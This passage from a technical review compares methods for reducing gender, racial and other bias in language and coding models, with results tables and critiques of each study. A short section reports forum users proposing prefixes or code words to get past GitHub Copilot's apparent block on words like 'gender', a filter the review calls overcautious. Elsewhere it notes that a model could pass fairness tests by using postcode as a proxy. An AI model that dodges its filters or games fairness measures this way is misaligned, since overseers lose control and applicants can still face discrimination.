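The method assumes that the biased training changed little except bias. But training on stereotyped sentences also changes a model's style and other behavior, and the subtraction reverses those changes too. The method also needed a lot of compute, because Xu and colleagues trained all the weights of the biased copy, again on eight large GPUs.

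### Editing a coding model

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Code Large Language Models via Model Editing*, tried to find the weights responsible for gender bias in coding models and change only those. They combined 320 professions with 13 adjectives to make 4,160 prompts, which follow the pattern of the 2023 tests with loaded function names. Each prompt ends partway through a function such as `find_best_nurses(nurses, personal_pronoun)`, at the point where the model has to say which pronoun the best nurses have.

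They did not aim for equal treatment, which they say can itself lead to unfair outcomes. They wanted the model's probabilities to match the shares of men and women in each profession. Their score measures the distance from that target, so lower is better:

FB-Score = |p("he") − share of men| + |p("she") − share of women|

For nurses, they put the shares at 45% men and 55% women. When asked for outstanding nurses, CodeGen 2B gave "he" a probability of 1.19% and "she" 73.32%, which gives a score of 0.62.

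This is a poor target for code. If a model had a perfect score, 55% of its functions would select only women and 45% would select only men. All of them would discriminate and fail a counterfactual test. A model that gave both pronouns a probability of zero would score 1.0, which is worse than the unedited CodeGen 2B's average of 0.72. Matching real shares makes more sense for a story about a random nurse, but even then the data are doubtful, because women make up far more than 55% of nurses in most countries.

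The editing method is still worth examining, because a developer could give it a better target. It searches for the responsible weights in steps:

1. Convert the activations before and after each layer into word probabilities, and find the layer that changes "he" and "she" the most. In CodeGen 2B, this was the last layer in 607 of 832 test cases.
2. Switch off each component of that layer in turn to see which one matters most.
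3. Feed the model a male and a female version of a text, and compare how each would change the component's rows of weights during training. This picked out 189 rows.
4. Pick out the single weights within those rows where the two versions differ most. There were 15,480 of these, which Qin and colleagues call neurons.

They then fine-tuned only the selected weights, and added 16 ordinary programming problems to the training to preserve the model's coding ability. The table shows the results of editing larger or smaller parts of two models. The coding score is the percentage of the other 148 problems in a standard set that the model solved on the first attempt.

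| Part edited | CodeGen 2B, FB-Score | CodeGen 2B, coding | Stable Code 3B, FB-Score | Stable Code 3B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 20.7% | 0.54 | 26.9% |
| All weights | 0.21 | 3.2% | 0.28 | 3.9% |
| One layer | 0.24 | 13.3% | 0.31 | 18.9% |
| One component | 0.25 | 14.5% | 0.20 | 22.1% |
| Selected rows | 0.37 | 21.1% | 0.36 | 25.7% |
| Selected single weights | 0.36 | 18.5% | 0.33 | 26.6% |

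Training all the weights nearly destroyed the models' ability to program, while editing selected rows barely reduced it and achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in bias. But Qin and colleagues tested the edited models on new combinations of the same professions and adjectives, in the same template, so it is unknown whether the edit affects the code a model writes when someone makes a normal request for a hiring function.

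ROME, a well-known method for correcting facts in a model, made the bias worse when tested. After the edit, CodeLlama 7B gave women a 98.7% probability when asked for better senators. ROME pushes the new answer's probability as high as it can, which works for a fact with one right answer, such as a capital city, but not when the goal is a certain proportion between answers.

Finding the right weights to edit gets harder as models grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) describes a model with 483,328 neurons, too many to test by switching each one off. The method therefore shortlists 150 neurons using a calculation that needs less computing power, then tests only those and edits 50, so any neuron the first calculation misses is never tested.

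### Steering with small models

The method of Tong and colleagues steers a large model without retraining it, using a small expert fine-tuned on anti-stereotyped sentences and a small anti-expert fine-tuned on stereotyped ones. At each step, it multiplies the large model's probability for every token by

(expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)^α

and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the large model continues "The woman worked as a" with "nurse" 40% of the time and "doctor" 10% (the figures are invented). If the expert gives both words 20%, and the anti-expert gives "nurse" 40% and "doctor" 10%, the method halves the first probability and doubles the second, which makes the words equally likely. That is with α at 1. With α at 2, "doctor" would become four times as likely as "nurse".

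Several hundred sentences of each kind were enough to train the small models. The same small models could steer a much larger model, so a larger model need not require more training, but both small models have to run alongside it for every token. The table compares steering Llama 3.2 3B this way with fine-tuning it directly, as measured on StereoSet. A stereotype score of 50 is neutral, and a higher language score is better.

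| Bias | Stereotype score: original | Steered | Fine-tuned | Language score: original | Steered | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67.3 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 94.9 | 92.8 | 94.6 |
| Race | 63.9 | 51.4 | 61.4 | 92.2 | 88.3 | 94.9 |
| Religion | 62.8 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 92.2 | 84.9 | 94.1 |

Steering almost removed the race bias by this measure, but somewhat reduced the model's language ability. By another measure, steering increased the bias. It nearly tripled the distance between the model's next-word probabilities for different racial groups, from 10.0 to 28.3. Tong and colleagues suggest that one measure reflects the average case and the other the worst case. They ran each experiment only once.

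### Filtering partial answers

Users of closed models rarely get the token scores that steering needs. *BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the generated text. The model writes up to eight versions of the first 128 tokens of an answer, and a separate reward model scores them for fairness. The filter keeps the best four, has the model continue them, and repeats this until the answer is complete. It returns the version with the highest score.

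To build the reward model, Cheng and colleagues collected 30,000 answers from five language models and had GPT-4 rate how stereotyped each one was. They kept about 4,200 pairs, each with a fair and a biased answer to the same prompt, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. A text's reward depends on how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the original.

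The filter lowered GPT-4o's bias score on every topic in a test of text continuation, for example from 10.4 to 6.7 for gender and from 13.9 to 12.1 for race. In a test where users try to manipulate the model, it also reduced the share of biased dialogues from 41.8% to 20.6%. But its effect varied with the model and task. In one type of dialogue, the share of biased responses from a small Qwen model rose from 97.6% to 100%.

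One reward model can work with many language models of any size, but using it takes a lot of computation each time the language model generates text. Because the language model generates eight versions at each step, it produces about eight times as much text as the user receives. For a large model used by millions of people, this could soon take more computation than fine-tuning the model once.

### Eight methods compared

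Xu and colleagues compared four training methods with four prompts on seven models. Four of the models were ordinary open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek's chat model). Two were open reasoning models of about the same size. The last was GPT-4o mini, a closed model that they could only prompt.

The self-awareness prompt warns the model about a type of bias, and the self-reflection prompt asks it to recheck its answer. The self-help prompt has the model rewrite the user's request to remove anything that invites bias. The fourth, a chain-of-thought prompt, asks the model to reason step by step about avoiding bias.

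The question-answering test uses the ambiguous questions from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The prompt offers only the two people or groups in the question as choices, though the model can still decline to choose. The other test uses five-turn dialogues in which the user often pushes the model towards prejudice. The table shows the average percentage of answers that were free of stereotypes.

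| Method | Questions: ordinary models | Questions: reasoning models | Questions: GPT-4o mini | Dialogues: ordinary models | Dialogues: reasoning models | Dialogues: GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 49 | 47 | 69 | 79 | 66 |
| Self-awareness | 66 | 59 | 57 | 91 | 93 | 94 |
| Self-reflection | 75 | 86 | 79 | 87 | 96 | 96 |
| Self-help | 88 | 75 | 92 | 76 | 79 | 72 |
| Chain-of-thought | 81 | 94 | 92 | 95 | 99 | 98 |
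| Supervised fine-tuning | 56 | 42 | – | 74 | 77 | – |
| DPO | 62 | 50 | – | 74 | 85 | – |
| Task vectors | 83 | 48 | – | 74 | 72 | – |
| Safe RLHF | 44 | – | – | 60 | – | – |

(The paper gives Mistral's question score after supervised fine-tuning as 81.17% in one place and 41.17% in another. The average above uses the higher figure.)

On average, prompting beat training for all six open models in both tests. Chain-of-thought was the best method in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and test. Prompting also worked better on larger versions of Qwen2.5, while the effect of training stayed about the same.

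Task vectors were the best training method on the questions for five of the six open models, and for DeepSeek's chat model they worked better than every prompt. But they also reduced the models' general ability. On a reasoning test with two options per question, Llama's accuracy fell from 94% to 60%, not far above guessing. The other training methods changed general ability by 3 points at most.

The comparison puts the training methods at a disadvantage that isn't obvious. Models score well on the test by saying that they can't tell, but Xu and colleagues used StereoSet sentences for all the training except Safe RLHF, and those sentences teach a model to replace a stereotype with its opposite rather than decline to answer. Safe RLHF made most models less likely to decline, and Xu and colleagues suspect that its reward for helpfulness made them too decisive. The test also has no questions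 with a clear answer, so a model that always declined would get full marks.

Unlike training, prompting uses extra tokens on every request. On the question test, self-awareness used 1.2 million tokens, chain-of-thought 2.2 million and self-help 6.9 million. To avoid paying for extra tokens, a company may prefer a trained model that is somewhat less fair.

### Side effects on other groups

Training against one bias can make another worse. Paraschou and colleagues used DPO to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against gender bias only, then tested them on nine attributes. Most overall scores improved. But on ambiguous questions, all three models got significantly worse on physical appearance, and scores on sexual orientation and disability also declined.

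Xu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their DPO training on gender alone worked about as well as training on every type of bias. But the two studies score ambiguous questions differently. Paraschou and colleagues accept only "unknown", while Xu and colleagues also accept the anti-stereotyped choice, so a model that switched from the stereotyped choice to the anti-stereotyped one would improve only under Xu and colleagues' scoring. Half of the questions Paraschou and colleagues trained on also had a definite answer, which may have taught the models to name somebody even when they should answer "unknown".

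Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four methods on ten models with up to 7 billion parameters. One method, BiasEdit, trains a small network to adjust a few of the model's weights until stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences are equally probable. Reducing one kind of bias often increased others or made the model less coherent. Tong and colleagues had found few such effects with their small experts, but they tested for them on the smallest GPT-2. A developer who trains a coding model against gender bias should therefore also check its code for age, race and disability bias.

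### Whether gains survive a different judge

Many of these results depend on a language model's judgement. GPT-4 rated the answers used to train BiasFilter's reward model, and it also graded the filtered text in the continuation test. The improvement on that test may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4 rates bias.

In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) tested this problem with pairs of climate messages that language models had written for men and women or for different age groups. One model rewrote messages to make each pair more alike in style. A second model accepted a rewrite only if it rated the pair as more alike, and a third model, not involved in the rewriting or selection, rated the results. With a simple rule for choosing which message to edit, the third model's ratings also showed an improvement in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, the effect was too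 small to distinguish from zero. The improvements were tiny, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 3, and Islam does not claim that they would matter to a reader.

The choice of measure affected the results more than the choice of judge. Some edits aimed to equalise a score based on words that express agency, certainty and commands. They cut the gap in that score between messages for men and women from 0.73 to 0.31, but two independent judges found the messages less alike than before. The judges also disagreed by up to 0.78 points when rating the same text, so scores from different judges can't be compared directly.

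Tests that run the code avoid the disagreement between judges, but a developer can still optimise the wrong measure. A model trained to pass counterfactual tests might learn to use postcode instead of race, which would improve its score without helping the applicants.

### Why results on text may not carry over to code

Qin and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only published attempt to reduce social bias by changing a coding model's weights. Three 2026 studies of biased code, by Chen and colleagues, Rabbi and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues, use other methods, such as prompting, dividing the work among model roles, or rewriting the model's reasoning. Rabbi and colleagues leave the weights unchanged even though they attribute the bias to them.

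The results in *BiasFreeBench* may not apply to code. A model can avoid a stereotype in conversation by saying that it doesn't know, but when asked for a loan function, it has to write a program. The fair program usually leaves a field out, and the training sentences about physicists don't teach a model to do that. The ranking of methods may also differ, since chain-of-thought did best on the benchmark's questions but had mixed effects on code.

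A model's ability to write code is also easier to damage than its ability to handle ordinary text. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) tested methods that make a model forget part of its training data. These methods had worked on ordinary text, but they left models practically unusable for programming. The paper deals with copyrighted, insecure and outdated code, not social bias. However, Qin and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained all the weights. Xu and colleagues checked general ability with reading, reasoning and truthfulness tests, which might not reveal that a model had become worse at programming.

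On the other hand, good training data should be easier to produce for code. A developer could have a model write many programs for the same request, run a counterfactual test on each one, and use DPO to train the model to prefer working programs that pass the test to those that fail it. No human rater or language model would have to judge what counts as a stereotype. The training set would also need tasks where the correct program uses sex, such as anaemia screening. Otherwise, the model could learn to leave sex out of every program.

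## Checking and repairing the code

A developer can run, read and rewrite a generated program before it affects anyone. Ordinary text is much harder to check. If a model writes a job reference that subtly undersells a woman, only a careful reader will notice, and two readers may disagree. If the model writes a hiring function, a script can run thousands of invented applicants through the function, check whether it treats any of them differently, and repeat the test after a repair. The test requires only the program, so it works for models of any size, open or closed.

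### Feedback from tests

Huang and colleagues generate tests from the code itself. Their tool parses a function into a syntax tree, which is a structured outline of the code. From the tree it reads the function's inputs and the values that the code compares them with. GPT-4 once wrote a function that favoured job applicants aged 30 to 50, and a simplified version might look like this:

```python
def assess_employability(age, education, experience):
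    if 30 <= age <= 50 and education in ("Master", "PhD"):
        return "high"
    return "low"
```

The tool finds the ages 30 and 50 here and adds others from other generated programs, such as 20 and 60. It then compares every pair of ages while holding the other inputs fixed. Four ages make six pairs, so with four levels of education and three of experience there are 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 comparisons. One compares a 20-year-old and a 30-year-old who both have a doctorate and five years of experience. It fails because the function returns "low" for one and "high" for the other. The model then receives a report of the failures and an instruction to correct the bias.

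The table shows the percentage of programs with any bias before and after this feedback. The short prompt tells the model to avoid bias, and the long one also tells it to think step by step and leave out attributes that may cause bias.

| Model | No instruction | Long prompt alone | Long prompt and feedback | Short prompt and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 CodeChat | 18.0 | 33.5 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
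| Claude Instant | 60.8 | 35.6 | 7.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.5 | 38.9 | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.1 | 27.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4 | 59.9 | 32.3 | 4.8 | 10.5 |

Huang and colleagues highlight the drop in GPT-4's bias score from 59.88% to 4.79%, but half of that drop came from the prompt, which lowered the score to 32.34% without any feedback. Feedback was more consistent than instructions, reducing bias in every model with every prompt, including CodeChat, whose bias rose with instructions alone. This is probably because a model often fails to detect bias in its own code, as GPT-3.5 did with most of its age-biased programs, and a failed test identifies the attribute at fault.

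A program can pass these tests and still be useless. If the function above returned "high" for everybody, it would pass all 72 comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared ten programs before and after repair and found that three behaved differently afterward. Ten is a small sample, but the paper has no larger check of whether repaired programs still did their job. Many programs failed to complete the task even before repair. The share that completed it ranged from 33% for CodeChat to 63% for GPT-3.5.

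The tests can also miss a biased rule if they don't include values that trigger it. The original set had no ages above 65, so a function with a special rule for people over 65 could pass. With values added from US census data, the tool found all 153 cases of bias in CodeChat's programs, up from 141, but testing took 66 minutes instead of one. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of values, so 4 ages make 6 pairs and 40 make 780. Huang and colleagues kept the smaller set as their default.

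Ling and colleagues used their tool Solar in a similar way. After each test, they gave the model a new prompt listing the attributes that had affected the result. Three rounds cut GPT-3.5's CBS from 60.58% to 8.77% and eliminated bias on race, religion and marital status. Pass@attribute, their measure of correctness, rose from 66.60% to 85.66%. They take this as evidence that the code also worked better, but code scores higher on this measure when it leaves out sensitive attributes, so removing bias raises the score even if nothing else improves.

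In both studies, the tool that guided the repairs also produced the final score. This is less of a problem for Solar, because its tests cover every combination of the listed values, so a program that passes them treats people with those values alike. It matters more for Huang and colleagues, whose tool would count a program as repaired if the only remaining bias affected people over 65. A fairer evaluation would use some values for feedback and hold back others for scoring.

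### Dividing the work among roles

Rabbi and colleagues tested whether bias falls when models divide the work as a software team usually does, deciding what a program should do before writing it. They used FlowGen, an existing framework in which copies of one model play different roles. In its waterfall version, a requirements engineer describes the task and an architect designs the program. A developer then writes it, and a tester runs tests and reports any failures for the developer to fix. In the Scrum version, all the roles discuss the task in a meeting before the work begins.

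The researchers ran each version once on the 343 Solar tasks, with GPT-3.5 in every role. The CBS counts only programs that run, and many did not. The program counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Roles | Programs that ran | Biased programs | CBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 331 | 119 | 35.95% |
| Waterfall, all four roles | 294 | 72 | 24.49% |
| Waterfall without the tester | 255 | 53 | 20.78% |
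| Waterfall without the architect and tester | 254 | 84 | 33.07% |
| Waterfall without the requirements engineer and tester | 211 | 78 | 36.97% |
| Waterfall, every role told to be fair | 293 | 91 | 31.06% |
| Scrum | 316 | 99 | 31.33% |

Rabbi and colleagues compare the waterfall team's 24.49% with the 60.58% that GPT-3.5 scored with a plain prompt. This exaggerates the benefit of teamwork, because a developer working alone in FlowGen scored only 35.95%. Adding the other three roles therefore cut the score by about a third, not by 60%. The rest of the drop must come from another difference between FlowGen's developer and the plain prompt, such as the wording of the instructions. Temperature isn't the cause, since GPT-3.5 scored 60.29% with the plain prompt at FlowGen's temperature of 0.8.

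The paper attributes much of the team's success to the requirements engineer, and says in places that removing this role alone raised the score to 36.97%. That run also lacked a tester, so it should be compared with the run that lacked only a tester, which scored 20.78%. Removing the requirements engineer as well added 16 points, while removing the architect instead added 12. Both roles describe the task before the developer writes any code. If they specify that a scholarship depends on grades and income, the developer has less reason to add a condition on religion. However, more than a third of the programs written without a requirements engineer and tester failed to run, so their bias is unknown.

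Telling the roles to be fair did not help. Rabbi and colleagues added the sentence "You should consider fairness to avoid social bias" to every role's instructions, and the score rose from 24.49% to 31.06%. It was almost as high when only the developer (30.54%) or only the tester (30.93%) received the sentence, and stayed close to the original when only the product manager or only the architect did. They suggest that when every role is responsible for fairness, none acts on it, but the developer and tester results count against that explanation.

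The increase may also be due to chance. Each version ran once, and the two scores differ by 19 biased programs. Assuming the runs are independent samples, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time even if the instruction had no effect. The same calculation gives about 0.2% for the gap between the waterfall team and the lone developer, so the evidence that teamwork helps is much stronger than the evidence that fairness instructions do harm.

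### The Fairness Monitor Agent

Test feedback is no use to a developer who has no tests for discrimination. Rabbi and colleagues therefore built the Fairness Monitor Agent (FMA), a group of model roles that look for bias by reading the code. It works in six steps:

1. A requirements analyst turns the request into a description of what the program should do.
2. A fairness analyst sorts the program's inputs into required and restricted ones. It restricts every input that the request does not clearly call for.
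3. A developer writes the program from the description and the two lists.
4. A functional reviewer looks for ordinary errors, and a repairer fixes them.
5. A fairness reviewer lists every condition that uses a restricted input and every required input that the program ignores.
6. A fairness repairer rewrites the whole function, which then goes back to step 4. The process stops when the fairness reviewer finds no faults, or after three rounds.

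Rabbi and colleagues justify restricting inputs by default by arguing that wrongly restricting an input causes a functional error that a later step can detect, whereas wrongly permitting one puts bias into the code that the functional repairer can't detect. A scholarship program that ignores grades would have such a detectable error. But a request for an anaemia test may not mention sex, and a program that uses one cut-off for everybody would run without error while misdiagnosing some patients.

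The next table compares FMA with Ling and colleagues' test feedback, on the same tasks and with GPT-3.5 in both cases.

| Stage | Test feedback: overall CBS | Test feedback: employment status | FMA: overall CBS | FMA: employment status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 60.58% | 33.24% | 48.40% | 22.16% |
| Round 1 | 29.15% | 13.94% | 27.99% | 18.08% |
| Round 2 | 15.39% | 9.10% | 21.87% | 16.91% |
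| Round 3 | 8.77% | 7.72% | 16.91% | 16.62% |

FMA did better than the waterfall team but worse than test feedback, even though it started from less biased code. Rabbi and colleagues report that FMA outperformed every other approach they studied, but their comparison leaves out test feedback, which the same group had developed earlier. FMA's result is easier to trust in one respect, because its agents never saw Solar's test results, so the final score is an independent check on the repairs.

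The paper also concludes that preventing bias before the code is written works better than repairing it afterwards, but its figures suggest the opposite. The developer had the lists of required and restricted inputs when it wrote the first draft, yet 48.40% of those drafts were biased. The plain prompt scored 60.58%, so the lists account for a reduction of at most 12 points, while three rounds of repair removed another 31. The lists may not account for even those 12 points, because FlowGen's lone developer scored 35.95% without any lists. A named ban worked much better on newer models such as GPT-4o, so GPT-3.5 may have been poor at following the lists.

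After three rounds, 58 of the 343 programs were still biased, and 57 of those treated people differently by employment status. Rabbi and colleagues think the reviewer, which is the same model as the developer, shares its tendency to link employment with income. A reviewer built on a different model might catch more of this bias, but the researchers didn't test one.

Shared assumptions can't be the whole explanation. Solar's feedback explicitly identified employment status as having affected the result, but 7.72% of programs still used it after three rounds. Some of these uses may be defensible, like those discussed earlier.

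### Repairing the reasoning

ProbeDebias, Sun and colleagues' tool for rewriting biased reasoning, works earlier, before the model writes the program. To detect bias, it adds a fixed sentence to the end of the reasoning: "Note that this reasoning contains bias based on sensitive attributes." It then measures the probability the model assigns to that sentence. The probability is high if the reasoning treats older applicants as riskier, because the sentence follows naturally, and lower if the reasoning is about grades and test scores.

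The measure of surprise is the average negative log-probability of the sentence's m tokens:

ℓ = −(1/m) Σ log p(token | reasoning and earlier tokens)

A formula then turns this into a score between 0 and 1, where β sets how sharply the score falls as surprise increases:

s = 2 / (1 + exp(βℓ))

When β is 1 and the model gives every token in the sentence a probability of 90%, ℓ is 0.11 and the score is 0.95, which suggests bias. At 10% per token, ℓ is 2.30 and the score is 0.18. An untrained model would not separate biased from unbiased reasoning this clearly, so Sun and colleagues train a small set of added parameters, about 31 megabytes, on reasoning that GPT-5.1 has labelled as biased or unbiased. The detector matched GPT-5.1's labels 86% of the time on models it had not been trained on.

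When the detector finds bias, a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, shortens the reasoning and removes any step that relies on a sensitive attribute. The original model then writes the program from the revised reasoning. The table compares this method with the chain-of-thought version of Huang and colleagues' fairness prompt. Quality is the PyLint score, where 1 is best.

| Model | Bias rate: before | Prompt | ProbeDebias | Quality: before | Prompt | ProbeDebias |
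|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

ProbeDebias reduced bias by an average of 83.73%, with almost no loss of quality. The prompt, which is far simpler to use, reduced bias about as much for the two Qwen3 models, but ProbeDebias was clearly better for Qwen2.5 Coder and DeepSeek's model.

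It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from removing bias. When Qwen3-Max shortened Qwen2.5 Coder's reasoning without instructions to debias it, the bias rate still fell from 0.58 to 0.30. The rate was 0.27 when Qwen3-Max removed bias without shortening the reasoning, and 0.09 when it did both. Perhaps any rewrite by a stronger model helps, because it gives the smaller model a better plan. Comparing ProbeDebias with reasoning that Qwen3-Max wrote from scratch would test this.

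The method did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Sun and colleagues applied it without retraining to 32 of Ling and colleagues' tasks, which involve attributes such as religion and marital status that the detector had not seen in training. They generated ten programs for each task, and the share with bias fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%. The difference is 18 programs out of 320, which could be chance. The detector had learned from three kinds of task (hiring, college admission and medical treatment), and the main results come from those same three. The two benchmarks also measure bias differently, which may account for part of the difference from the main results.

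This method doesn't work with most closed models, because users need the model's weights to add the detector and must be able to replace the model's reasoning with the edited version. The detector also reads at most 300 tokens, so it could miss a stereotype that appears late in a long chain-of-thought.

### Word filters

A cruder check blocks certain words. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a thread on GitHub's user forum, developers complained that GitHub's coding assistant stopped making suggestions in files that contained words such as "gender" or "sex". One of them worked on software for the fashion industry, where age and gender are basic categories. Another suggested adding a prefix to the word or using code words to get around the problem.

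Users in the thread blamed a list of banned words, but this is unconfirmed. GitHub says in its documentation that Copilot Chat, the assistant's chat feature, may scan prompts and responses to block harmful content. GitHub does not mention a word list in its description of the filter.

A filter on the word "gender" is a poor way to prevent discrimination. It would block a program that compares men's and women's refusal rates, but miss a biased rule if the field had another name, such as `x_gender` or `category_2`. When Sun and colleagues tested keyword matching as a way to detect biased reasoning, it missed a quarter of the biased examples, and more than a third of the examples it flagged were not biased.

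### The cost of repair

Running tests is quick: Huang and colleagues' default set took under a minute for all of CodeChat's programs. Model calls are the larger expense. A repair based on test feedback used about 600 to 1,000 tokens on average, including the prompt and the answer. FMA needed about 15 calls for each task. The FlowGen experiments took about 82,000 calls and cost $558, or roughly 20 calls and 14 cents per program. ProbeDebias adds a call to a large model and a second attempt at the program whenever it detects bias.

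A company pays these costs once per program, so they are small for a program that will decide thousands of loans. They would be harder to justify for every function an agent writes, since most make no decisions about people. A tool could save money by checking only programs that read personal data, though it would have to recognise them reliably.

Rabbi and colleagues ran both FlowGen and FMA only on GPT-3.5, so it is unknown how much repair a current model would need. A newer model might write fewer biased drafts and follow the reviewer's reports more closely.

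### What the checks miss

The loan program described earlier, which refuses everyone in a mostly Black district, would pass Solar's tests and those of Huang and colleagues. FMA has a better chance of catching it, because the fairness analyst should restrict the postcode unless the request calls for it, and the reviewer should then report the rule that uses it. Rabbi and colleagues did not test this. The restriction also would not help with a proxy that the task needs, such as income in a loan program.

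All four studies repaired single functions with explicit rules, so their low bias scores may not apply to machine-learning pipelines, where coding models used sensitive attributes most often. A reviewer could delete the race column from a pipeline, but proxies for race would remain. If counterfactual tests guided the repair, each round would require retraining the classifier.

Bias is harder to test for in large projects. Every task in Rabbi and colleagues' study asks for one method that returns true or false, in a small class where each field has a clear name and a list of possible values. In a company's software, an applicant's age might come from a database under an abbreviated name, pass through several files and affect a decision much later. A tester would first have to find the code that makes the decision, and could not try every combination of values for a record with a hundred fields.

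A more practical test would take a sample of real records, change one sensitive attribute in each and rerun the whole program. With 1,000 records and five possible values for race, that takes 5,000 runs, however many other fields there are. If the team keeps this test with the project's other automated tests, it will also run each time an agent changes the code.

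## Differences by prompt language, country and developer

Tests that change an applicant's race or age protect the people a program makes decisions about, but not the developers who request the program. If a model writes worse code for requests in Hindi than for the same requests in English, developers who work in Hindi benefit less from it. The tests' lists of sensitive attributes also leave out caste and other characteristics that matter in many countries, which is a problem because the models are used worldwide.

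### Early gaps between English and Chinese

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multi-Lingual Bias of Large Code Models in Code Generation*, gave nine open coding models the same short programming problems in English and Chinese. GPT-3.5 translated the problems, and two of the researchers checked every translation. One problem asked for a function that reports whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. Given the English version, DeepSeek-Coder 33B wrote a loop that checked the balance after each transaction. Given the Chinese version, it wrote this:

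```python
return sum(operations) < 0
```

This line checks only the final balance. With transactions of 1, 2, −4 and 5, the balance drops to −1 before ending at 4, so the function wrongly reports that it never went negative.

On average, the models solved at least 13% fewer problems in Chinese than in English. A 37.8% fall quoted from this study is an extreme case. The survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) gives this figure for the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama writing Java. The average fall in Python was 17.2% for base models and 14.3% for instruction-tuned ones. These percentages seem to be relative to the English score, so a model that solved 40% of the problems in English would solve about 33% in Chinese after a 17.2% fall.

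*From Effectiveness to Efficiency* (2024) compared English and Chinese prompts on eight open and two commercial models. Correctness differed between the languages on 12% of the tasks. Efficiency differed on 39% of the correctly solved problems, so some developers may get slower code because of the language they prompt in, even when it passes the same tests.

### Where the gaps have closed or reversed

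*Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, 2026) used 230 Python and 230 Java tasks from real open-source projects. Native speakers corrected the translated prompts, and function names stayed in English so that the tests would run. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed their tests.

| Code | Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Italian |
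|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | GPT-4o mini | 23.4 | 30.0 | 22.4 | 24.1 | 23.9 |
| Python | DeepSeek-V3 | 26.9 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.3 |
| Python | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.1 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| Java | GPT-4o mini | 32.8 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| Java | DeepSeek-V3 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 25.7 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Java | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.1 | 32.3 | 17.9 | 35.0 | 37.3 |

All three models did better at writing Python when prompted in Chinese than in English. In one task, a function had to return all the subclasses of a class. The code from the Chinese prompt collected them in a set, which removes duplicates, while the code from the English prompt used a list and failed.

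The advantage of Chinese prompts is less certain than it looks. It is only 7 to 15 of the 230 tasks, depending on the model. Afrin and colleagues ran every prompt ten times at a temperature of zero, and they counted the ten nearly identical results as separate evidence in their statistical test. The advantage also disappeared when they asked for 100 whole Python classes instead of single functions. On the class tasks, Claude did significantly better in English (12.8%) than in Hindi, Spanish or Italian (8.3% to 10.3%).

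Claude has the largest gap in the table, for Hindi and Java. Much of it may come from code that did not compile, since the share that compiled fell from 49% with English prompts to 34% with Hindi ones. The other two models did not have this problem with Hindi.

*A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (Tokumasu, Kondo et al., 2026) tested a wider range of languages. Most of its problems came from AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site that publishes in Japanese and English. The table gives the percentage of AtCoder's easiest problems that five models solved in Python.

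| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese | Thai | Slovak | Finnish | Bulgarian | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.6 | 92.6 | 94.2 | 64.6 | 77.2 | 66.1 | 23.3 | 34.9 |
| o3-mini | 94.7 | 95.8 | 94.2 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 83.6 | 93.1 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 3.7 | 45.5 | 20.6 | 40.2 | 42.3 |
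| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 87.8 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 53.4 | 65.6 | 14.8 | 60.8 | 61.4 |

The three strongest models did about equally well in English, Japanese and Chinese. On the hardest problems in the study, models sometimes did worst when prompted in English. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 63.5% of these problems in Japanese and 50.3% in English, and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 58.2% in Chinese and 52.9% in English.

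The source of the problems may explain some of these reversals. AtCoder's users discuss solutions online, and a model trained on Japanese discussions could recognise a problem more easily in Japanese. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks originally written in English, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 both did best in English, by 6 to 12 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 57.3% there in Japanese and 28.8% in English, but its typical English answer was 16 lines long, compared with 38 in Japanese. Incomplete answers are a more likely cause of its low English score than trouble understanding English.

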